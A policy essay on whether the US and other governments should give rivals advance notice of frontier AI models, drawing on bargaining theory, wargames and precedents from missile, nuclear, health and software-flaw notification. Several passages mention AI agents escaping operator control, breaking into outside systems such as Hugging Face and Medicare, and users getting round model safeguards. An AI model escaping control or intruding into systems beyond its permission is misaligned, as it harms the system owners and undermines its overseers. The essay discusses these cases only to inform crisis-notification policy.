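The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that private information can cause wars that neither side would otherwise choose. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. If both think state A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

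Now suppose A has a secret cyber capability that raises its chance of winning to 85%. A expects 75 from a war and won't settle for less. But B still thinks A's chance is 60% and won't concede more than 70, so they fight. If A could reveal the capability convincingly, B would concede up to 95 and the two could settle.

AI may make such mistakes more common, because each side could reasonably expect to win a confrontation. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and the tests that measure them are often imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its adversary had already broken into its computers.

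Green and Long's problem limits what A can achieve by telling B. If A reveals enough to convince B, B may repair its systems and bring A's chance of winning back to 60%. A has more reason to tell B when B will be slow to respond, or when A values the settlement more than the advantage.

Telling a rival about a system that is not yet ready can be dangerous even if everyone believes the announcement. Suppose A announces that its chance of winning a war will rise from 60% today to 90% next year. B expects 30 from fighting now and nothing from fighting next year, when A will be able to demand almost everything. B may attack at once unless A can convincingly promise not to use its new strength. Fearon's argument therefore gives clearer support for telling a rival about an existing advantage than about a future one.

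### A reason to strike first

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this fear to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to build it first. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, including a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. The other is that states understand this and put their survival first. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect China or Russia to consider attacking American data centres or chip factories before the United States finishes building it.

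Secrecy would prevent such an attack only if it lasted, and they think a project of that size probably can't be hidden. If they are right, a government that says nothing gains some time, but a rival that later discovers the project has an extra reason to fear its purpose. Under the same assumptions, a bare announcement is also hazardous, because a rival that hears "we will have a decisive weapon in six months" learns how long it has to attack. Notice would be safer if it came earlier and with an offer, as Niels Bohr reasoned about the atomic bomb.

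Katzke and Futerman envision offering a verified agreement that nobody will build superintelligence. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They also believe inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. The models of 2026 give little support for that belief. Mythos Preview was a commercial developer's general-purpose model, and a bank and an intelligence agency were soon both using it.

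The first assumption is doubtful too. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself thinks countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons could defeat even a superintelligence. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Nobody has claimed that Mythos Preview could disarm a nuclear power, so telling a rival about a model like it carries little risk of provoking an attack. The danger would be much greater if both governments believed a system could do this.

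### What would make reassurance credible

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems. Promises and penalties that matter to a country today may seem trivial once it is far more powerful. Intentions also change, because a new president may want different things and the current one may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

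They doubt that a state can solve these problems by accepting a loss up front. Advance notice causes such a loss, since the state gives up some of its lead and can't recover it whatever it does later. Suppose notice sets a state back 5 units and prevents an attack that would set it back 50. A peaceful state would give notice, and so would an aggressive one, because it needs to survive until it can exploit its advantage. The rival therefore can't tell from the notice which kind of state it is dealing with.

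Penalties that depend on later behaviour work better in principle. A government that breaks a public promise may damage its reputation. Patell and Guest think this is too little on its own, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country may stop caring what others think. They are more hopeful about deposits. An aggressive state that expected to gain 100 from exploiting its AI would have no reason to do so if it would forfeit a deposit worth 120. Governments have little experience with such deposits, and the sum might have to be enormous.

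The most complete way to reassure a rival would be to make the act it fears impossible, for example by building AI systems that are unable to help attack other countries or that reliably refuse to. The rival would have to be confident that this was true of every powerful system it knew about and that there were no others. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

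Advance notice most directly addresses this fear of hidden systems. A rival that has repeatedly been told about models before their release has a little more reason to believe that it knows about the important ones, but later discovering one undisclosed model can undo much of that confidence. It may not matter whether the government or the company decided to stay silent. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American power. The Chinese government might well blame the US government for hiding a model that US officials had only just heard about.

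Patell and Guest use extreme examples and expect reassurance to be easier in reality. An adversary may doubt that AI can deliver total dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would want to crush anyone. It may also expect to catch up. Reassurance then only has to keep the adversary's fear below the level at which it would risk a war. Private assurances are weak evidence because a government can give them without meaning them, but regular talks let the adversary reassess American intentions each time, which helps with the worry that those intentions will change.

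### What 43 games can show

No government has faced this choice about a superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play as states and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides what research to fund. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

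Governments in these games tended to react slowly. The facilitators concluded that states and the public will constantly deal with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of development or invest in anticipating what comes next. The facilitators also think people who rely on public information probably have a limited or mistaken picture of what is going on. Company teams often stressed safety when they spoke to governments but neglected it internally.

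Secrecy didn't keep discoveries safe in the games, where theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always needed cooperation between competitors, but deception was common, and teams found it hard to trust each other even after agreeing to slow down.

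These findings support both sides, because frequent theft makes secrecy look less useful and frequent deception makes notice from a rival look less reliable. The evidence is also weak. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote up their own impressions, and they filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI or AI policy or were training to, so they may have brought the field's expectations about races with them. The rules also allowed secret moves, so some teams were bound to know more than others.

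Role-play can reveal moves that planners hadn't thought of and give officials practice making decisions with poor information. It can't show how often a real government would steal a model or attack a data centre. Researchers could learn more about the effects of early notice by running the same scenario many times with experienced officials and randomly choosing which groups hear about a model early.

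### What Washington could say

If a model is good at finding software flaws and due for release within weeks, Washington could tell Beijing that it exists, broadly what it can do and when to expect it. The United States would lose little by doing so, because Beijing will soon know anyway, and Chinese repairs to software used in both countries would also leave criminals with fewer targets. Details of unrepaired flaws could go to the software's makers, who need them most. Washington would have a stronger reason to wait if American systems were still badly exposed and it believed that Chinese agencies would use the warning to start looking for the same flaws.

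An internal model that greatly speeds up AI research is a harder case. Silence is better if the secret is likely to last, the weights are poorly protected, and Washington has no restraint to offer in return. If Chinese intelligence will probably find out, an early conversation is better, provided that Washington can credibly explain how it will limit the model's use, because otherwise officials would only be telling a rival that it is losing.

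If an AI agent escapes its operator's control and gets into Chinese government computers, Washington should tell Beijing at once. The intrusion might look exactly like an American attack, and Beijing may have only hours to decide how to respond. Washington would reveal very little by saying that the agent is not acting on US orders, and the channel the two governments agreed on in 2026 is meant for such incidents.

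## How did other fields make warning foreign governments routine?

The United States and Russia have told each other about tests of long-range missiles since 1988, and they kept doing so after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most countries have also promised to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks that could cross a border. Software companies have their own customs for sharing news of security flaws.

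| Arrangement | What prompted it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Fear of mistaking a test for an attack | Planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | The other country | Date, launch area, impact area | Cruise and shorter-range missiles |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Spread of ballistic missiles | Planned launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | None | Other subscribing states | Class of missile, launch window, area, direction | Cruise missiles; wartime launches, according to the US |
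| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Chernobyl | Radioactive release that could endanger another country | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the IAEA | Time, place, cause, size of release, weather | Nuclear weapons |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | SARS | Event that may become an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | World Health Organization | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, measures taken | None in the text |
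| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Disputes between researchers and software makers | Discovery of a flaw | Custom, often 90 days from report to publication | The maker, then companies that can help with repairs | Technical details | Governments may keep flaws they find |

### Missile launches

A radar crew that sees a missile rising may have only minutes to decide whether it is a test. Earlier agreements between Washington and Moscow covered only some launches. A 1971 agreement applied to missiles flying beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. A 1972 agreement required both governments to warn ships and aircraft to avoid an area, but they didn't have to say why.

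By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had written almost the same rule on giving notice of missile launches into their draft of START, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons. The Americans proposed separating the rule from the treaty in mid-May, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The two sides signed the rule as its own agreement on 31 May, but did not sign START until 1991.

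The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) requires each country to tell the other, at least 24 hours ahead, when and where it plans to launch a missile and where the missile will come down. For a launch from a submarine, the country need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which doesn't reveal the submarine's position. The launching country also decides how large an impact area to declare. A notice is valid for four days, and a country that postpones the launch within that time needn't send another. The agreement does not require either country to describe how well the missile works.

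In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found no reported disruption since the agreement took effect. Russia says it kept sending notices after 2023, when it suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It even gave notice before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. Most compliance records are confidential, so Alberque and colleagues infer part of their finding from the absence of complaints. That is reasonable evidence, because each country watches for the other's launches and would gain from exposing a missed notice.

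A notice can still fail to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine, and officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the crews.

Attempts to do more have gone badly. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data day and night. It never opened, because the two governments couldn't resolve disputes over American missile defences, funding, tax and liability. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow, clearly defined agreements last while ambitious ones often fail. The narrow ones may last partly because they are so easy to maintain, so their survival doesn't prove that they have prevented a war.

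#### The Hague Code and China's test

The Hague Code of Conduct was meant to spread the practice to the rest of the world. It had 93 subscribing states when it began in 2002, according to the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*, and now has 145. The code is voluntary. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that it has no clear deadline and no firm definition of the missiles it covers. It also has no mechanism for verifying notices, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute.

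Compliance has been patchy. Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States started sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. Although reciprocity can keep an arrangement like this going, here the lack of it gave Russia a reason to stop.

China has never subscribed. On 6 July 2026, it launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile from a submarine into the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). It had told several governments beforehand, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before the test and contained too little detail. In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, 41 governments asked all countries to give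 at least 24 hours' notice. They argued that regular notice would not constrain anyone's military development.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that its "goodwill in providing advance notification" should not be "hijacked by geopolitical calculations", as Gokce (2026) reports in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*. China regarded its notice as a favour, but the Americans judged it by a deadline China had never accepted. If China had agreed to a deadline, both governments would at least have known whether China had met it.

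Alberque and colleagues think China may avoid a launch notification agreement with the United States because American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch. China also has a smaller arsenal than the United States and relies on concealment to protect it. But it has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not object to every form of advance notice.

### Nuclear accidents

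The Soviet government did not tell other countries when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes ruled out a leak of their own, concluded from the wind that the fallout had come from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow about it. Soviet officials announced the accident that evening.

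Governments adopted a convention on notification only five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers accidents at sites such as reactors, fuel plants and waste facilities if the radiation might endanger people in another country. The government must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the IAEA, even if a private company caused the accident.

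Under the convention, a government must share the information it has at the time, such as the cause it suspects, the quantity released and the weather forecast, and send updates later. It therefore can't put off the first notice just because its investigation isn't finished. Each country must also have a contact point available at all hours. Australia and OpenAI had no such arrangement when the company reported the Medicare breach in 2026.

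The convention's list of things that can trigger a notice does not include nuclear weapons, though a separate article lets governments report other accidents voluntarily. The five official nuclear powers have said they would voluntarily report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Declarations collected by the IAEA show that Egypt took these promises into account when it ratified. Leaving the most secret activities out of the binding duty probably made the convention easier for the five powers to accept, but it also means that foreign governments have no right to a warning about accidents in those activities.

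Countries are still joining the convention, including Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. But no government reported an accident when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally, in autumn 2017. French and German scientists traced it to an area around the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm people, so whoever released it could argue that the duty to notify didn't apply.

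### Disease outbreaks

In November 2002 people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard rumours in February, and China's health ministry reported the outbreak on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known patient fell ill. The delay broke no international rule, because the regulations then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

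Chinese officials kept hiding cases of SARS, which eventually killed 774 people. In April a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. The authorities then raised the city's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005, and these took effect in 2007. The regulations cover health events in general rather than a fixed list of diseases. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notice.

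A government can delay the deadline by being slow to assess an outbreak, so the regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports. WHO can ask the government whether a report is true, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government then refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

The new rules had a hard test on 31 December 2019, when WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the Wuhan health authority's website. China had not yet formally notified WHO of the cases. WHO asked the Chinese government about them on 1 January and got an answer on the 3rd. This was later than the regulations allow, but still much faster than in 2003.

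Even a prompt first notice would not have been enough. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the Covid-19 virus by early January 2020, but foreign scientists had no sequence to work with until 11 January, when a researcher in Shanghai let an Australian colleague publish his sequence. The authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory the next day and did not confirm until 20 January that people could infect one another. In 2021 an independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, recommended that WHO should be free to publish such information without a government's approval.

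### Why a government might wait

When South African scientists found the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, their government reported it at once, as the regulations require. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, although WHO advised against it. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing theirs for being good at detecting variants.

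A government may delay a warning because much of the harm from delay can fall on other countries. In an invented example, a government finds some odd cases and thinks there is a 20% chance that they are a dangerous new disease. If it reports them, travel bans will do its country 10 units of harm. If it waits a week to learn more and the disease is dangerous, the delay will do its own people 30 units of harm, an average of 6. Waiting looks better for the government, even if the delay would do other countries 200 units of harm in the dangerous case, an average of 40.

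If there is a 70% chance that foreigners will discover the outbreak during that week and impose the bans anyway, the government's expected loss from waiting rises to 13, which is the original 6 plus 7 from the bans. The loss from reporting is still 10, so the government does better by reporting. The two losses are equal when the chance of discovery is 40%. Independent detection can therefore make governments more honest even if nobody punishes silence, and so can a promise not to impose bans on a country that reports.

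Uncertainty makes waiting easier to justify, because most unusual clusters of disease cases turn out to be harmless and officials don't want to raise a false alarm. Embarrassment can also delay a warning. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries have had a launch notification agreement since 2005, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles. India didn't use its hotlines and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later. Pakistan had obviously noticed the missile, so India had nothing to gain by hiding it, and its silence could have led Pakistan to treat the accident as an attack.

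### Software flaws

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the company that makes it and keep quiet while the company prepares a fix. Many publish after 90 days whether or not the fix is ready, to stop companies from delaying forever. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is mostly a custom among private companies and researchers, and it doesn't generally entitle governments to early notice.

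The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown showed how awkward this can be. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and carrying them out in advance. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its memory. An attacker could use these traces to read another program's passwords, or the data of another customer on the same cloud computer. The flaws affected most modern computers, including nearly all those with Intel processors.

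Google's security team, Project Zero, had found the CPU flaws by June 2017, as Gayde explains in *Intel warned Chinese companies about CPU vulnerabilities before US government*. Google told Intel on 1 June. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news came out early and they published on 3 January, 216 days after Google told Intel.

During that time, Intel told a small group of customers about the flaws, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. Both learned of them before the US government did, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), citing the Wall Street Journal. Intel said it had planned to brief the government before 9 January and that the news breaking early had prevented this, Digital Trends reported. That doesn't explain why Intel had left the briefing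 until the last week or so of the seven months the flaws were kept secret.

Intel had practical reasons for its choice of companies. Lenovo had to update the computers it sold, and Alibaba had to protect the many customers who shared its machines. A government agency could do much less to repair a processor, though it could have prepared advice. CERT/CC, a US-funded centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, also learned of the problem from the public announcement. It first told people to replace their processors, then advised them to install software updates instead.

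An official at the Department of Homeland Security said, "We certainly would have liked to have been notified of this," according to MacSurfer. Lenovo said a nondisclosure agreement with Intel had prevented it from sharing the information. When a House committee asked the companies involved why they hadn't told the government, most gave the same kind of reason, PubKGroup reported.

Some security researchers worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws through the two companies. Alibaba said it was "speculative and baseless" to claim that the government had been told, and researchers quoted in Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* knew of no evidence that anybody had misused the information. The episode shows that a company may warn businesses in a rival country before its own government if those businesses are more useful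 for repairs.

#### What governments do with the flaws they hear about

Intel might also have worried that American spies would use the flaws. The United States has a procedure for handling flaws that aren't publicly known, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in November 2017. When a federal agency finds such a flaw, a board of officials from intelligence agencies and civilian departments decides whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for spying. They consider how many people use the software, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. If they keep a flaw secret, they review that decision every year.

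The US government reported that it had disclosed 39 software flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept secret. Keeping a flaw secret can cause harm if others learn how to exploit it. The National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before somebody leaked the tool in 2017. Within weeks, criminals or foreign agents used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

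China's 2021 rule, by contrast, requires a company to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before anyone has a fix. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If Intel told Lenovo about a flaw like Spectre today, Lenovo would probably have to report it to the ministry within two days.

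In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a very serious flaw in Log4j, widely used free software, and told the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

An American developer whose model finds flaws in Chinese products must therefore choose between leaving them unrepaired and telling the makers, in which case the Chinese state will also find out. American companies don't have to report flaws to the US government in this way, so it may know less than the Chinese government about a flaw that an American model discovered.

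### What a new AI model lacks

The notice systems that work best have a trigger that both sides can recognise. A rocket launch has a date and a place, so officials don't have to debate whether it has happened. AI developers may need weeks of testing to learn what a new model can do, and they may disagree about when an ability becomes dangerous. The amount of computing used in training is easier to define, which is why the EU uses it, but a bank can't work out what to repair from that number.

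A useful AI notice also has to contain more sensitive information than a notice about a missile test or a nuclear accident. The United States can tell Russia where a missile will land without saying how accurate it is, and a government can report a radiation leak without explaining how its reactor works. But an AI notice is of little use unless it describes what the model can do, which is what a rival most wants to know.

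Reciprocity helps the United States and Russia keep exchanging missile launch notices, because both test missiles and both fear that a test could be mistaken for an attack. Only a few countries have developers that train frontier AI models. The United States and China could exchange notices about them, but Portugal would have none to offer in return. The nuclear accident convention suggests that notification can still work when some countries have nothing to offer, since many countries without reactors belong to it. But the countries with reactors also have neighbours with reactors, so they expect to need warnings themselves.

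Independent detection is the hardest feature to reproduce. Satellites can detect a launch, Sweden detected Chernobyl in two days, and doctors can notice a strange disease in their patients. People outside the developer normally can't detect a model that is deployed only internally. A low chance of discovery makes waiting more attractive, by the arithmetic above, and a developer that wants to delay can also say it is still testing.

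A government may not know about the model either. The 1986 convention requires states to notify others of accidents at private companies, but it relies on national regulators who already require those companies to report accidents. No federal law specifically requires American AI developers to do the same.

One notice is also unlikely to be enough for an AI model. A missile lands within about half an hour, but developers may keep improving a model after they announce it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Updates like those under the nuclear accident convention would therefore suit AI better than the four-day notice used for missiles.

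AI incidents fit the older warning systems better than new models do. An agent's break-in to a foreign computer happens on a definite date, and the owner may be able to see it in the computer's records. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents this way in July 2026, but Services Australia appears not to have noticed the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI wrote.

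## How would advance notice of an AI system work, and could it be believed?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Nothing they have published requires either government to disclose a new model before its release. The agreement is still the closest thing to an advance notice system between rivals, so anyone designing one would probably start from it.

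### The US–China channel

The idea goes back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the alert system at their Washington summit later that week.

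Each government published its own description of the deal, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts describe a dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House used the term "SI", for super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump's officials use SI as another name for AI, so the texts probably mean the same thing. Still, an official who didn't want to report an accident with an ordinary chatbot could say that the chatbot was not a super intelligence. The texts also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

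Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said either government would be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention this sharing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

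Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

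The two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear what happened. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi would meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The channel doesn't cover the mere existence of a new model, because a model is not an incident unless something goes wrong with it. Exchanging test methods needn't reveal a new model either, because American officials can explain how they test hacking skills without naming the models they have tested. The channel could still reveal an internal model by accident. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, an honest report to Beijing would have revealed something about what OpenAI was testing internally. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), Gilad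 Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### What the channel lacks

Neither the US nor China has defined an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will sit at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

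Without a shared definition of what to report, honest officials could come to distrust each other. Suppose the United States reports every break-in by an AI agent and China reports only those that cause physical damage. American officials who discovered a Chinese break-in that caused no physical damage would think China had hidden it, even though China had followed its own rule.

It is also unclear who would handle advance notice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, including CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the State Department. None of them is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or talks with China about risk. Responsibility is divided in China too. Lee and Hedlin write that many of the people there with the most technical experience work at private research institutes,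 which have no authority to demand access to a company's best models.

Whoever answers the phone will also need information from developers. Lee and Hedlin's objection that developers don't currently supply it applies to China too. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator and can't enforce them. A notice system for new models would also lack enforcement, so each government would first need a rule requiring its developers to report to it.

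### When should a notice fall due?

Such a rule needs a trigger, the event or threshold that makes a notice due. The table compares four.

| Trigger | When it fires | How a developer could evade it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Train on many small clusters, or use more efficient methods | The scale of the project, but little about its abilities |
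| Capability test result | When the developer runs the test | Postpone the test or do it badly | What the model can do |
| Internal deployment | When staff start using the model for their work | Describe ordinary use as testing | That a usable model exists |
| Planned release | A set time before release | Keep the model internal | Little that will not soon be public |

Training compute is the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance, so this trigger can give the earliest notice, but a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. At the higher rate, it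 would take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, far below the thresholds in Californian and European law. Developers can also make a smaller model more capable by letting it work for longer on each problem, which doesn't add to its training compute. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then receive notices about many harmless models.

Other governments would learn most from a test result, but the developer decides when to run the test and how hard to try. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes tests in both the United States and China as at an early stage and largely unstandardised. It also notes that models change after deployment, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. A model that falls below a threshold in March could therefore cross it in June. Barnett thinks benchmarks miss too many important abilities to support clear red lines.

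Internal deployment could trigger the notice, since it has a date the developer can look up. The rule would have to stop companies from calling a month of ordinary work "testing", perhaps by dating deployment from the first day anyone outside the evaluation team uses the model. This trigger would also cover models the developer never intends to sell.

A planned release is the easiest trigger for notice to check afterwards because its date is public. Developers could give notice late by changing their plans at the last minute, unless the rule required them to wait out the notice period before release. The rule would also have to define "release", since some models go to a few partners before the public.

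Lee and Hedlin describe a Chinese framework that could help with the definition. It comes from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green models in full and release yellow ones in stages or only to approved researchers, but must hold red ones back for review. Notice could be required for any model rated yellow or red, even if the developer then decided not to release it.

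Internal deployment looks like the best trigger for a first notice, with test results following as updates. A notice at that point is early enough to be useful, and the developer already has a real model to describe. Training compute records are more useful for checking whether a developer has failed to report a model.

### The rule applied to Mythos Preview

Suppose a rule had required notice within 14 days of internal deployment. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so the notice would have been due on 10 March, 16 days before the leak and 28 days before the announcement.

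In this case a release rule could have worked just as well. A notice due 30 days before the announcement would have fallen on 8 March. Anthropic had early-access customers by 26 March, so a notice due 30 days before any outside use would have fallen by 24 February. But if Anthropic had kept the model internal for a year before releasing it, the rule would have required no notice for the first 11 months.

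The deadline should apply to when the foreign government hears. If Anthropic had told Washington on 10 March and Washington had taken 14 days to tell an ally, the ally would have heard on 24 March, two days before it could read about the model in Fortune. A developer could avoid this delay by notifying both governments at once, but Washington might not want a company to make that decision.

Anthropic may not have known by 10 March how good the model was at hacking, so the notice would have had to include what the company knew at the time and a promise of updates, like a notice under the nuclear accident convention. The draft below is invented but uses facts Anthropic published later.

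| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and home government | Anthropic, United States |
| Trigger | Internal deployment on 24 February 2026 |
| Type of system | General-purpose language model, more capable than any the developer sells |
| Abilities of concern | May find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software; tests continue |
| Evidence | The developer's own tests; no outside confirmation yet |
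| Current users | Staff, and the number of outside customers, if any |
| Incidents | Any unauthorised action outside the developer's systems, or "none known" |
| Plans | Limited access for defenders; no date yet |
| Next update | 24 March, or within 24 hours of a serious incident |
| Contact | A named official and a technical expert, reachable day and night |

The draft leaves out the training methods, the location of the weights and any unrepaired flaws. A government that received it could put more security staff on call, fix the flaws it already knew about and ask for access. At Britain's current pace of eight days per repair, 28 days would have been enough to clear a good part of a backlog. The notice alone would not have helped anyone find new flaws.

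### How much to tell, and how many governments

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each government independently has a 1% chance of leaking the notice before the announcement, the chance of at least one leak is about 24% with 27 recipients and about 86% with all 193 members of the United Nations.

A developer that plans to tell every government about a model might as well publish the information. If the information is only that the model exists, publishing may even be better, because no government would then discover that others had heard first. But publishing would also alert criminals and competing companies, so it is a poor choice if the developer needs time to protect the weights.

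Detailed test results should go to fewer governments. An ally with its own testers can check the results and look for what the developer missed, while a government without testers would benefit more from repaired software and practical advice. A rival could receive a short notice like the draft, without the test results behind it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China could begin similarly, by exchanging a limited amount of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder this.

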